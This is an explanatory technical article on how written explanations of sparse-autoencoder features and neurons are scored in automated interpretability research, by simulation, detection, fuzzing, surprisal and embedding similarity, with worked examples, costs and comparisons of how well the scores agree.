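# Measuring interpretability by scoring and embedding written explanations of features

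## Feature dictionaries, written explanations and what a score is meant to show

Automated interpretability is a family of methods in which one language model describes, in ordinary words, what an internal part of a neural network responds to, and another tests the description and gives it a score. Researchers treat the score as a sign of how understandable the part is, and they average scores over many parts to compare different ways of dividing a network into parts.

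### From activations to features

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream, which is the main vector passed from layer to layer, holds 512 numbers for every token. The vectors encode information the model has computed from the text so far, but "as lists of raw numbers, they are opaque to a human reader" (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

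The obvious thing to look at is a neuron, a single unit inside a layer that outputs one number for each token. Some neurons match recognisable concepts. Others, which researchers call polysemantic, seem to respond to several unrelated concepts. The best-known example, from an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap. Any single neuron is then part of many directions and responds to unrelated concepts. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*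 (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that the overlap is tolerable only if few concepts are present at any one time.

That story is now disputed. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the classic examples, some of them Cammarata's own. Based on preliminary audits, it estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) in one open language model have one main job. The companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, still counts some neurons as genuinely polysemantic. The field built feature dictionaries because of superposition, whoever turns out to be right.

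A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features at a time. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard form:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $h$ is a much longer list with one number per feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild $x$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

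$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term grows when the rebuilt vector is far from the original. The second grows with the total size of the feature activations, so minimizing it pushes most of them to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Designers also have to fix the length of each feature's output vector. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector, by shrinking $h$ and stretching the output vectors. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few activations. The dictionaries that Wang and colleagues trained have about 16,000 features each, of which roughly 50 to 820 are active on a given token.

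The activation of a feature $f$ is $h_f = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_f \cdot x + b_f)$, where $w_f$ is a row of the encoder matrix $W_E$. The feature contributes $h_f v_f$ to the reconstructed vector, where $v_f$ is a column of the decoder matrix $W_D$. The encoder therefore determines when the feature fires, and the decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction. With $x = (3, 1)$, $w_f = (1, 0)$ and $b_f = -2$, the feature fires at strength 1; if $v_f = (0.6, 0.8)$, it adds $(0.6, 0.8)$. The vector $v_f$ affects the network itself only when a researcher replaces the activations with the reconstruction, or steers the network by adding a multiple of $v_f$ to the activations.

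These equations do not require $w_f$ and $v_f$ to agree. Cunningham and colleagues made them agree by setting the decoder to the transpose of the encoder, because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that defines it. The standard form does not have this constraint. The difference matters when writing explanations, because a good description of when a unit fires can leave out what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example that uses a neuron rather than an SAE feature. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when that neuron activates does not mention John.

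### One feature through the pipeline

A large dictionary has too many features for people to read through, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) automated the reading in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They illustrate their pipeline with a real feature that responds to words that mean going back.

They first ran 10 million tokens of web text through the network and the SAE and recorded where each feature fired. This feature fired on "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", but not on "frozen pizzas, snacks". They then gave 40 passages on which the feature had fired to an explainer, in their case the language model Llama 3.1 70B. Each passage was 32 tokens long, with the firing tokens marked and a list of how strongly the feature fired on each. The explainer wrote that the feature responds to prepositions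 and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context". Writing such explanations for a million features would cost about $200.

In the last step, a scorer, also a language model, receives the explanation and some new passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. In the illustration, the scorer picks "We needed to go back-to", "The term 'regression' was" and "game species were driven", and rejects "baritone Christopher Dylan" and "except for students entering". Driving game animals somewhere is movement but hardly a return, so a tighter explanation ("words for returning") might well have led the scorer to reject the third passage, which the looser wording allows. The score measures how well the scorer's answers match the recorded activations, and the explanation is supposed to be its only source of information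 about the feature.

A feature has to fire before anyone can explain it, though. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never fired in the 10 million tokens, so an average score over explained features excludes them.

### Correlation, ranking and embedding

How the score is calculated depends on what the scorer had to produce. If it predicted an activation strength for every token, the natural way to compare its predictions with the real activations is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relation. For example, real activations of 0, 0, 4, 2 and predictions of 0, 1, 3, 2 have a correlation of about 0.94, and doubling every prediction would not change it. The simulation score, the oldest of these measures, is a correlation of this kind.

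If the scorer instead gives each text a degree of confidence, the usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen activating text ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. Suppose two activating texts get 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-activating ones get 0.5 and 0.2. The activating text scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

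There is also a way to score without asking a language model any question at all. A text embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with related content get similar vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more; in an invented two-number version, "return to base" might become (0.9, 0.1), "retreat" (0.8, 0.2) and "frozen pizzas" (0.1, 0.9). Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them and ignores their length:

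$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The similarity score is 0.99 for "return to base" and "retreat", and 0.22 for "return to base" and "frozen pizzas". Paulo and colleagues treat the explanation as a search query, rank texts by their similarity to it and use the AUROC as the embedding score. Other researchers compute the cosine similarity between two explanations to see whether they mean the same thing.

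### Four claims behind one number

If the explanation of the return feature scores well, the narrowest conclusion is that this scorer, given this explanation, can tell these activating texts from these non-activating ones.

A score can also support a broader conclusion, that the feature itself is interpretable, meaning that some short description fits it. A high score is stronger evidence for this than a low score is against it, because one good explanation shows that such a description exists, while a bad one may only mean that the explainer missed the pattern. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the language models of 2023 sometimes struggled with patterns that depend on the next or previous token.

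Cunningham and colleagues drew an even broader conclusion, about whole dictionaries, from the average score of 150 features per method. Their SAE dictionaries scored well above random directions, the network's own coordinates, and two classical decompositions, principal and independent component analysis, although the lead shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. A higher average shows that one dictionary is better only if the sampled features are typical and the texts, explainer and scorer treat both dictionaries alike. The average also does not measure what the dictionary failed to capture. For example, a dictionary in which every feature fired on one fixed word would score very well but explain very little of what a language model does.

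The fourth claim is that the feature plays the described part in the network's computation. Predicting activations from text does not test this. One feature that Cunningham and colleagues examined by hand fires on apostrophes. When they removed it from the residual stream, the main effect was to make the token "s" less likely to come next, as in "let's". The explanation "fires on apostrophes" would have scored well without mentioning this effect. A feature can also score poorly despite having a clear effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input. Its detection score (how well a scorer picks out the activating texts) was only 0.6, so someone sorting features by score might have discarded it. Interpretability scores and steering performance are also only loosely related across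 whole dictionaries. When Wang and colleagues ranked 90 SAEs by interpretability score and by how well their features steered a model, the Kendall coefficient between the two rankings was about 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it, for example with another draw of texts or another explainer, gives the same result. It is valid if it captures what people say it captures, so the same score can be valid for the claim about the sentence and invalid for the claim about the network. The claim about the network requires causal faithfulness, which means that the explanation correctly states what changes in the network's behaviour when someone changes the feature.

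Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, study only reliability, which they call a precondition for validity. That seems right, but a reliable score need not be valid. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, observes that a flaw present in every version of a test adds no variation between versions, so repeating the test will never expose it. Agreement between human and machine scorers has a similar limit. *C²R* (2026), which introduces an SAE training method, had three annotators redo the explaining and scoring for 30 features. The annotators matched GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of individual predictions, and the human and machine scores correlated at 0.74. This is decent evidence that the machine scorer can stand in for a human one, but it leaves open whether either has correctly identified what the features do.

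### Where the scores are in use

According to van der Ben and colleagues, these scores have become the main way to assess how interpretable SAE features are. SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs, includes one such score. A language model describes a feature and then predicts which held-out texts activate it, and the score is the share of predictions it gets right. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, stores explanations and scoring runs, and Paulo and colleagues released their explanations for Gemma and Llama dictionaries with it. Papers that propose new SAE designs, such as *C²R*, report these scores for both the new and older designs.

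Feature dictionaries are less central to interpretability research than they were in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had moved much of its effort to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons included newer models solving more problems without writing out their reasoning, and a growing need to investigate actual misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team had reported its own turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some newer tools do not use a dictionary. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a model to turn a whole activation vector into text and another to rebuild the vector from that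 text.

Researchers are still developing SAEs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson presented a variant that averages over conversational turns, and they still call SAEs a valuable tool. The scoring methods do not need a dictionary. Tigges and colleagues applied them to plain neurons, and a judge model given only a neuron's written description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

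## Scoring an explanation by the activations it predicts

If an explanation is right, someone who has only the explanation should be able to predict when the unit fires. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) turned this into an automatic test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and later scores are mostly variations on it. They studied neurons because feature dictionaries for language models were not yet common. Nick Cammarata proposed asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and in a 2026 essay he argues that most neurons do have one main function.

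### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how an OpenAI team explained the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all. The team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the network and recorded how strongly each neuron fired on each token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest single activations and gave them to GPT-4 as a list, with one token and its activation per line. GPT-4 replied with a short description of the neuron.

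GPT-4 was also the scorer in the test, a role called the "simulator" in this method. It received the description and some new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 (inactive) to 10 (the neuron's maximum). Its instructions included a warning that most activations would be 0.

The simulator assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and its prediction is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, if it puts 50% on 7, 25% on 6 and 25% on 4, the prediction is 6. To get all the predictions from one prompt instead of using a separate prompt for every token, the researchers write out the excerpt with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. A language model computes how likely each possible next token is at every position in a text, so a single pass gives the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10 everywhere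 an activation should stand.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. Take the text "and then went back home", which has five tokens, and the feature from the last section that responds to words for going back. The activations here are invented:

| | and | then | went | back | home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

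Both rows have a mean of 2. Writing $a_i$ for the real activations and $p_i$ for the predicted ones, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}} = \frac{37}{\sqrt{62 \times 26}} \approx 0.92$$

Now suppose the explanation had been "verbs of movement", and the simulator had given 6 to "went" and 3 to "back". Swapping just these two predictions lowers the correlation to 13/√(62 × 26), or about 0.32. To score well, then, an explanation has to identify the right token, not just the right kind of passage. Strong activations also count for much more than weak ones. In the original calculation, "back" alone contributes 28 of the 37 in the numerator, so an explanation can be wrong about many weak activations and still score well.

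### What the 2023 scores showed

In its summary, OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored badly. A little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of those neurons "not very interesting". Scores were lower for larger networks, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. More capable models wrote higher-scoring explanations, though people still wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its explanation and revised it based on how the neuron responded to them.

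One worry was that GPT-4 might write explanations that another copy of GPT-4 could decode but a person could not. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes, Bills and colleagues checked this by asking people, who preferred the explanations with higher scores. The notes also describe an experiment relevant to dictionaries, in which the team started from random directions in layer 10 and repeatedly adjusted each one to raise its score. The directions reached an average score of 0.718, better than about 98.5% of neurons, while neurons in the same layer averaged 0.147. The comparison favors the directions because the neurons had not been tuned to do well on this test. But it shows that the layer contained directions that GPT-4 could explain, so the explainer was not the only reason for the neurons' low scores.

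Scores also depended on details of the set-up. Lee and colleagues repeated the measurement with a cheaper simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and got an average of about 0.12 for randomly chosen neurons. Neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's release averaged only 0.23 in their test, with GPT-4 as the explainer and the original prompt. The weaker simulator probably explains part of this drop. Selection probably explains another part, because neurons picked for a high score on one noisy measurement tend to score lower on the next. Changing the layout of the examples from a list of tokens and activations to ordinary text followed by the strongest tokens raised the average for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when GPT-3.5 was the explainer, but made no real difference with GPT-4.

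A high score did not guarantee an accurate explanation either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the 0.6% of neurons with the best-scoring explanations and found a precision of 0.64, meaning that the neurons fired only 64% of the time when their explanations implied they would.

These averages depend as much on the explainers of 2023 as on the neurons, so they don't settle what neurons are like. The method has outlasted the results. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues still included simulation among the four standard scores they tested for repeatability.

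### From neurons to dictionaries

Within months, Cunningham and colleagues applied the same test to SAE features with a few changes. They took one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a web-text collection, found the 20 fragments on which a feature fired most strongly, and showed five of them to GPT-4. They used GPT-3.5 as the simulator because OpenAI's public API returned token probabilities for that model but not for GPT-4. The simulator predicted activations on five more of the strongly activating fragments and five random ones, which they call "top-and-random" scoring.

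The test mixes random fragments with strongly activating ones because it has only ten fragments of 64 tokens, or 640 tokens in total. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 has only about a 6% chance of firing at all in 640 random tokens, and the correlation is undefined if all the real activations are zero. Adding strongly activating fragments avoids this problem but makes the test easier, because the simulator can raise its score a lot just by telling the fragments with large activations from those with small ones. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, scores were much lower, but SAE features still outscored the other decompositions, especially in early layers.

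Cunningham and colleagues chose the random fragments only from those in which the feature's activation varied, so the test excluded texts on which the feature never fired.

Among the first five features in one of their dictionaries, an explanation about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one about surnames 0.33, and one about legal terms 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so the simulator would have done slightly better by reversing its predictions. That description fits nearly every English verb, so it gives the simulator little information about when the feature fires. The highest score, 0.57, went to an explanation that mentions the number 5 and adds that the feature also fires more weakly on personal names and some nouns. These don't seem to form a single concept, but a simulation score measures how well a description predicts activations, and a description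 that lists two unrelated things can predict them well.

### Why treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier?

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation of an SAE feature should work as a binary classifier, separating texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. They consider predicting the strength of each activation the wrong test.

Part of their argument is that an explanation has little practical use for finding where a feature is active if it cannot rule out the contexts where the feature is inactive. They estimate that a typical SAE feature activates in less than 0.01% of relevant contexts, yet simulation usually tests explanations only on those.

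The other part is statistical. They suggest that because features are almost always inactive, most of the variance in a feature's activation comes from whether it fires, and little from how strongly. It is possible to check when this is true. Suppose a feature $h$ fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and that when it fires, its strength has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = p(1-p)\,m^2 + p\,s^2$$

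The $m^2$ term comes from the difference between firing and not firing, and the $s^2$ term from differences in strength when the feature fires. A classifier that is always right about whether the feature fires, and guesses the strength $m$ each time it does, captures all of the $m^2$ term and none of the $s^2$ term. With $p = 0.001$, $m = 4$ and $s = 2$, it captures 80% of the variance, and its guesses have a correlation of about 0.89 with the real activations. With $s = 4$, it captures only 50%, and the correlation is 0.71. Making the feature rarer barely changes either figure. The argument therefore depends on active strengths being fairly similar, which sparsity alone does not guarantee. Cunningham and colleagues describe their features as heavy-tailed, with occasional very large activations, so for some features the classifier may miss a substantial part of the variance.

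The strength of an activation can also carry meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, examined a feature for Arabic script in a small one-layer model. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activated it were Arabic, compared with 98% of those with an activation above 5. Larger activations also had larger effects on the model's predictions, so it matters most to explain the strong activations correctly. A yes-or-no score treats a weak activation like any other, so "Arabic script" would lose points for the many weak activations on other text, which would barely affect a correlation score. Purity scoring and other methods that rank texts by activation strength keep some of this information.

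I do not think this defeats the case for a classifier, but it does limit it.

### Detection

In detection scoring, the scorer receives the explanation and five short texts in random order. It labels each text 1 if it predicts that the feature fires anywhere in the text, and 0 if not. It does not have to identify which token the feature fires on or estimate how strongly it fires. Paulo and colleagues repeat this until the scorer has labeled 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature, with the activating texts spread evenly from the weakest activations to the strongest.

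A feature that EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, discusses in a 2024 blog post makes a convenient example. It fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the five texts, invented here, are these, and that two explanations are competing:

| Text | Feature fires? | "The word 'stop'" | "'Stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| please don't stop now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
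| it won't stop raining | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the bus stop was empty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a bag of frozen peas | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| she reads every evening | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With either explanation, four of the five answers are correct, an accuracy of 0.8. "The word 'stop'" is too broad. It matches both activating texts and one other, so its recall is perfect but its precision is only 2/3. "'Stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It matches only one of the activating texts and no others, so its precision is perfect but its recall is 1/2.

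Balanced accuracy, which EleutherAI uses, is the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating texts and its accuracy on non-activating texts. The broad explanation scores (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83, and the narrow one (1/2 + 1)/2, or 0.75. For yes-or-no answers, balanced accuracy equals the AUROC if ties count as half. Researchers can also use the probability the scorer gives each answer, which ranks the texts more finely.

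If a random text without the word "stop" replaced the bus stop text in this example, the broad explanation would score a perfect 1. Simulation has the same weakness when it uses only activating texts. EleutherAI points out that a simulator could then mark "stop" everywhere and still reach a high correlation.

Balanced test sets can also make an overly broad explanation look accurate. Suppose 100 texts in a million activate a feature, and an explanation picks out those 100 and 900 others. Nine out of ten of its picks are wrong, but its balanced accuracy is above 0.999 because 900 mistakes are a tiny share of the 999,900 non-activating texts. The correlation between its picks and the feature's actual activations, over the whole million, would be only about 0.32. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) applied two sanity checks, the Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test, to 18 such measures.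 Only five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC is not among them. Paulo and colleagues have a good case for testing on non-activating texts, but a correlation over a realistic mix of texts would be a stricter test than a balanced yes-or-no score. Activating texts are so rare in such a mix that the test set would have to be enormous.

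### Fuzzing and surprisal

In fuzzing, the scorer again sees the explanation and five texts, but some tokens in each text are enclosed in markers, and the scorer should return 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation. In one worked example from the prompt, the explanation is about positions in American football, and the text mentions a "defensive end". The markers are around "defensive" and "to the", so the right answer is 0, even though the text is about the right subject. As in detection, the score is the share of correct answers, or a balanced or ranked version of it.

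In its 2024 version, EleutherAI used 70 activating texts per feature. It marked the real activating tokens in 50 of them and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other 20. The scorer, Llama 3 70B, was very bad at spotting the wrong marks, which EleutherAI found concerning because random tokens ought to be easy to reject. With this uneven split, the choice of formula also matters. A scorer that always answered "correct" would have an accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

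Surprisal scoring does not ask the scorer a question. It measures whether the explanation makes a text easier to predict. The scorer is a base model, meaning one trained only to continue text, and it reads each text twice, once after the explanation $z$ and once after a fixed stand-in $\tilde z$, "Various unrelated sentences". The value of the explanation for a text $x$ is

$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

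If "it won't stop raining" has a log-probability of −20 after the explanation and −22 after the stand-in, its value is the difference, 2. If "a bag of frozen peas" has log-probabilities of −12 and −11.5, its value is −0.5. The subtraction is necessary because some texts are easy to predict whatever comes before them. The surprisal score is the AUROC of these values.

The calculation covers every token in the text, so an explanation that identifies the topic can score well even if it is vague about where the feature activates. Paulo and colleagues think their version could be improved.

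### What the scores cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, at 2024 prices:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

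With the same scorer, all-at-once simulation costs about six times as much as detection. Llama and Claude gave similar detection and fuzzing scores to the same explanations, but Claude's simulation scores were higher on average, which suggests that simulation needs the stronger model. Paulo and colleagues therefore think it is fairer to compare detection with Llama to simulation with Claude, which costs more than 50 times as much. All-at-once simulation also requires the probabilities of tokens in the prompt. The companies behind the leading closed models did not provide these, so anyone using those models had to simulate one token at a time.

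Prices have changed since then, but the difference in the number of tokens has not. With a cheaper score, researchers can test more texts per feature, including texts that activate it weakly or not at all.

### Two features on which the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues looked for explanations that did well on one score and badly on another. Both features below come from layer 8 of the same Gemma 2 9B dictionary.

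One explanation describes "verbs that link a subject to additional information" and adds that the writing tends to be formal. Its fuzzing score is 0.9, but its detection score is 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. The feature fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento" and "this is technically correct syntax". The scorer correctly identifies a linking verb when "is" is marked, but predicts that the feature will not fire when it is given the same sentences without markers. It also wrongly picks a sentence containing "prevent larger issues down the road is better in the long run", which has a linking verb too. The explanation identifies the kind of token but not the contexts in which the feature fires on it. Most English text contains linking verbs, so the kind of token is not enough to tell which passages activate the feature. In both activating examples, "is" comes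 directly after "this". Two examples are weak evidence, but an explanation that mentioned the preceding word might have scored higher on detection.

The other explanation, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", has a fuzzing score of 0.97 and a simulation score of 0.19. In fuzzing, the marked text is either a link or something else, and the scorer only has to tell which. In simulation, the scorer has to predict which parts of the link activate the feature, and the explanation doesn't help with that. The fuzzing score is the better summary for someone who wants to find passages with such links, but the simulation score is better for someone who wants to know which parts of a link the feature responds to.

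Paulo and colleagues selected these cases because the scores disagreed. Across 800 explanations, fuzzing scores correlated positively, but far from perfectly, with both detection and simulation scores. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the explanation identifies the right tokens but misses the context. A high fuzzing score with a low simulation score suggests that it identifies the right region of the text but not the exact tokens.

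## Comparing an explanation with texts by embedding similarity

The scores in the last section all need a language model to make predictions from the explanation. The embedding score of Paulo and colleagues takes less compute because it needs only a text-embedding model.

### The explanation as a search query

The explanation serves as a search query, and the activating texts are the documents it should retrieve. Paulo and colleagues put the fixed instruction "Retrieve sentences that could be related to the interpretation" in front of every explanation. The score is the AUROC of the cosine similarities between this query and the test texts.

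Take the feature for words about going back. The similarities here are invented, as are two of the non-activating texts:

| Text | Feature fires? | Similarity to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| will return to about its | yes | 0.62 |
| were forced to retreat | yes | 0.55 |
| want to quickly circle back | yes | 0.31 |
| the train moved slowly north | no | 0.40 |
| a summary of last year's budget | no | 0.28 |
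| frozen pizzas, snacks | no | 0.22 |

Three activating and three non-activating texts make nine pairs. The activating text has the higher similarity in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. In the ninth, the train text ranks above the "circle back" text. The AUROC depends only on the order of the similarities, so it requires no cut-off, and adding 0.3 to every similarity would not change it.

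The main advantage of embedding similarity is its low price. Scoring a feature on 100 texts takes about 4,000 input tokens. At $0.13 per million tokens, scoring 100,000 features costs about $50, roughly a twelfth of the cost of detection with Llama 70B. Scoring a revised explanation costs even less, because only the new explanation needs embedding.

The embedding model can also be small. Paulo and colleagues used one with 400 million parameters and found no significant improvement with one of 7 billion, though they think they did not investigate this enough. In *SFAL*, Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025) embed explanations to find features with similar explanations. Going from the 0.6-billion to the 8-billion-parameter version of the Qwen3 embedding model only raised their score's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.62 to 0.63 for features of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.53 to 0.55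 for features of Llama 3.1 8B.

The wording of the instruction may matter more than model size. Adding a retrieval instruction to the 8-billion-parameter model raised the Llama figure from 0.55 to 0.60 but made no difference for Gemma. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) argues that such sensitivity undermines evaluations of embedding models in general. Embedding scores are therefore directly comparable only when they come from the same model and instruction.

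### Agreement with other scores and with people

Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for 800 explanations of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 to 1. The last column comes from a separate study with human raters.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal | Human ratings |
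|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | – | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.73 | – | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | – | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | – | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 | – | 0.34 |

The embedding score agrees well with surprisal and detection, which depend on the passage as a whole, but much less with fuzzing and simulation, which depend on the exact tokens where the feature fires. This makes sense because the embedding model compresses each text into a single vector, and the score doesn't use information about where in the text the feature fired.

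In the human study, people read an explanation next to a text and chose one of four ratings:

1. The explanation is not related to the text.
2. It is vaguely related.
3. It is incomplete but present in the text.
4. It describes the activation of the tokens.

The study covered 81 explanations and about 700 texts, and each feature's rating was an average over at least five texts. The embedding score had the lowest correlation with these ratings, 0.32, just below surprisal's.

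Part of the gap probably comes from the question the raters were asked. The top rating is about tokens, so the raters were doing something close to fuzzing, which ranked first. The sample of 81 explanations is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.32 is wide, running from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. That is still below the interval for fuzzing, which starts at about 0.55.

A follow-up study, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), got more favorable results for embeddings. Paulo and Belrose left out the explanation and used an activating text as the query instead. They measured how much closer it was, on average, to other activating texts than to non-activating ones, did the reverse for a non-activating query, and turned the results into an AUROC. For comparison, people took a test on 56 features in which they saw four activating texts and one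 non-activating text, with some tokens highlighted, and had to pick the one that did not belong.

People's accuracy on a feature correlated at 0.48 with its embedding result and at 0.50 with its detection score, so an embedding model with 22 million parameters did about as well as detection. Fuzzing reached 0.69, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same odd-one-out test as the people, reached 0.84. Paulo and Belrose think the main weakness of embedding scoring is its low sensitivity to the activating token. They doubt that marking the token would help, because an off-the-shelf embedding model is unlikely to use the markers correctly. The embedding results here did not depend on explanations, so badly worded explanations cannot be the whole problem.

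### A feature for "plus" and a feature for motion

Two examples from Paulo and colleagues show both sides of this weakness. The first is a feature in layer 24 that fires on the word "plus". Its explanation is long and abstract, and mentions "logical operators and conjunctions in text, including simple addition". Its simulation score is high, at 0.73. Given "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs", the simulator correctly predicts that the feature fires only on "plus".

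The embedding score is only 0.43. The other activating texts include "Plus my potato bread I made on the ANZAC Day" and a line about a Wonder Woman comic that ends with "Plus interviews". Building costs, baking and comics have no subject in common, and none of the texts is about conjunctions. A passage from a grammar textbook would probably have been closer to the explanation than any of them. With 100 texts of each kind, an uninformative explanation will often score between about 0.42 and 0.58, so 0.43 is not evidence that the explanation is worse than useless.

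The second feature, in layer 16, has the opposite pattern, with an embedding score of 0.74 and a simulation score of 0.04. Its explanation covers verbs, prepositions and adverbs that "connect clauses or indicate direction, movement, or progression". Most of the activating texts mention motion, so the embedding model ranks them highly. But the explanation is nearly useless for finding which token activates the feature. In a passage about a business with "three months to close down", where everybody "waited for Mr. Smith to speak", the simulator predicted activations on "waited" and the second "to", and missed the real activation in "to close down".

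The explanation of the motion feature could help someone find the kind of passages that activate the feature, but it does not describe what the feature detects. The explanation of the "plus" feature identifies the right word, but this does not raise its embedding score.

### Why topic outweighs grammar

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen even if the embedding model has encoded the grammar. Suppose every text vector has length 1 and consists of a topic part and a grammar part at right angles to each other, with a share $g$ of the squared length in the grammar part. Then the similarity of two texts is

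$$\cos(u, v) = (1-g)\,c_{\text{topic}} + g\,c_{\text{grammar}}$$

where $c_{\text{topic}}$ and $c_{\text{grammar}}$ are the cosine similarities of the two parts taken separately. If $g = 0.05$, going from unrelated to identical grammar adds 0.05 to the similarity, while the same change in topic adds 0.95. Small differences in topic would then easily drown out grammar.

Real embeddings are less neatly divided than this, but there is evidence that they contain information about grammar. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a vector, on three sentence-embedding models. The probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations with high accuracy. A probe can learn to use only the directions that carry grammar, but cosine similarity always uses all of them, so a low embedding score does not show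 that the pattern is missing from the embeddings.

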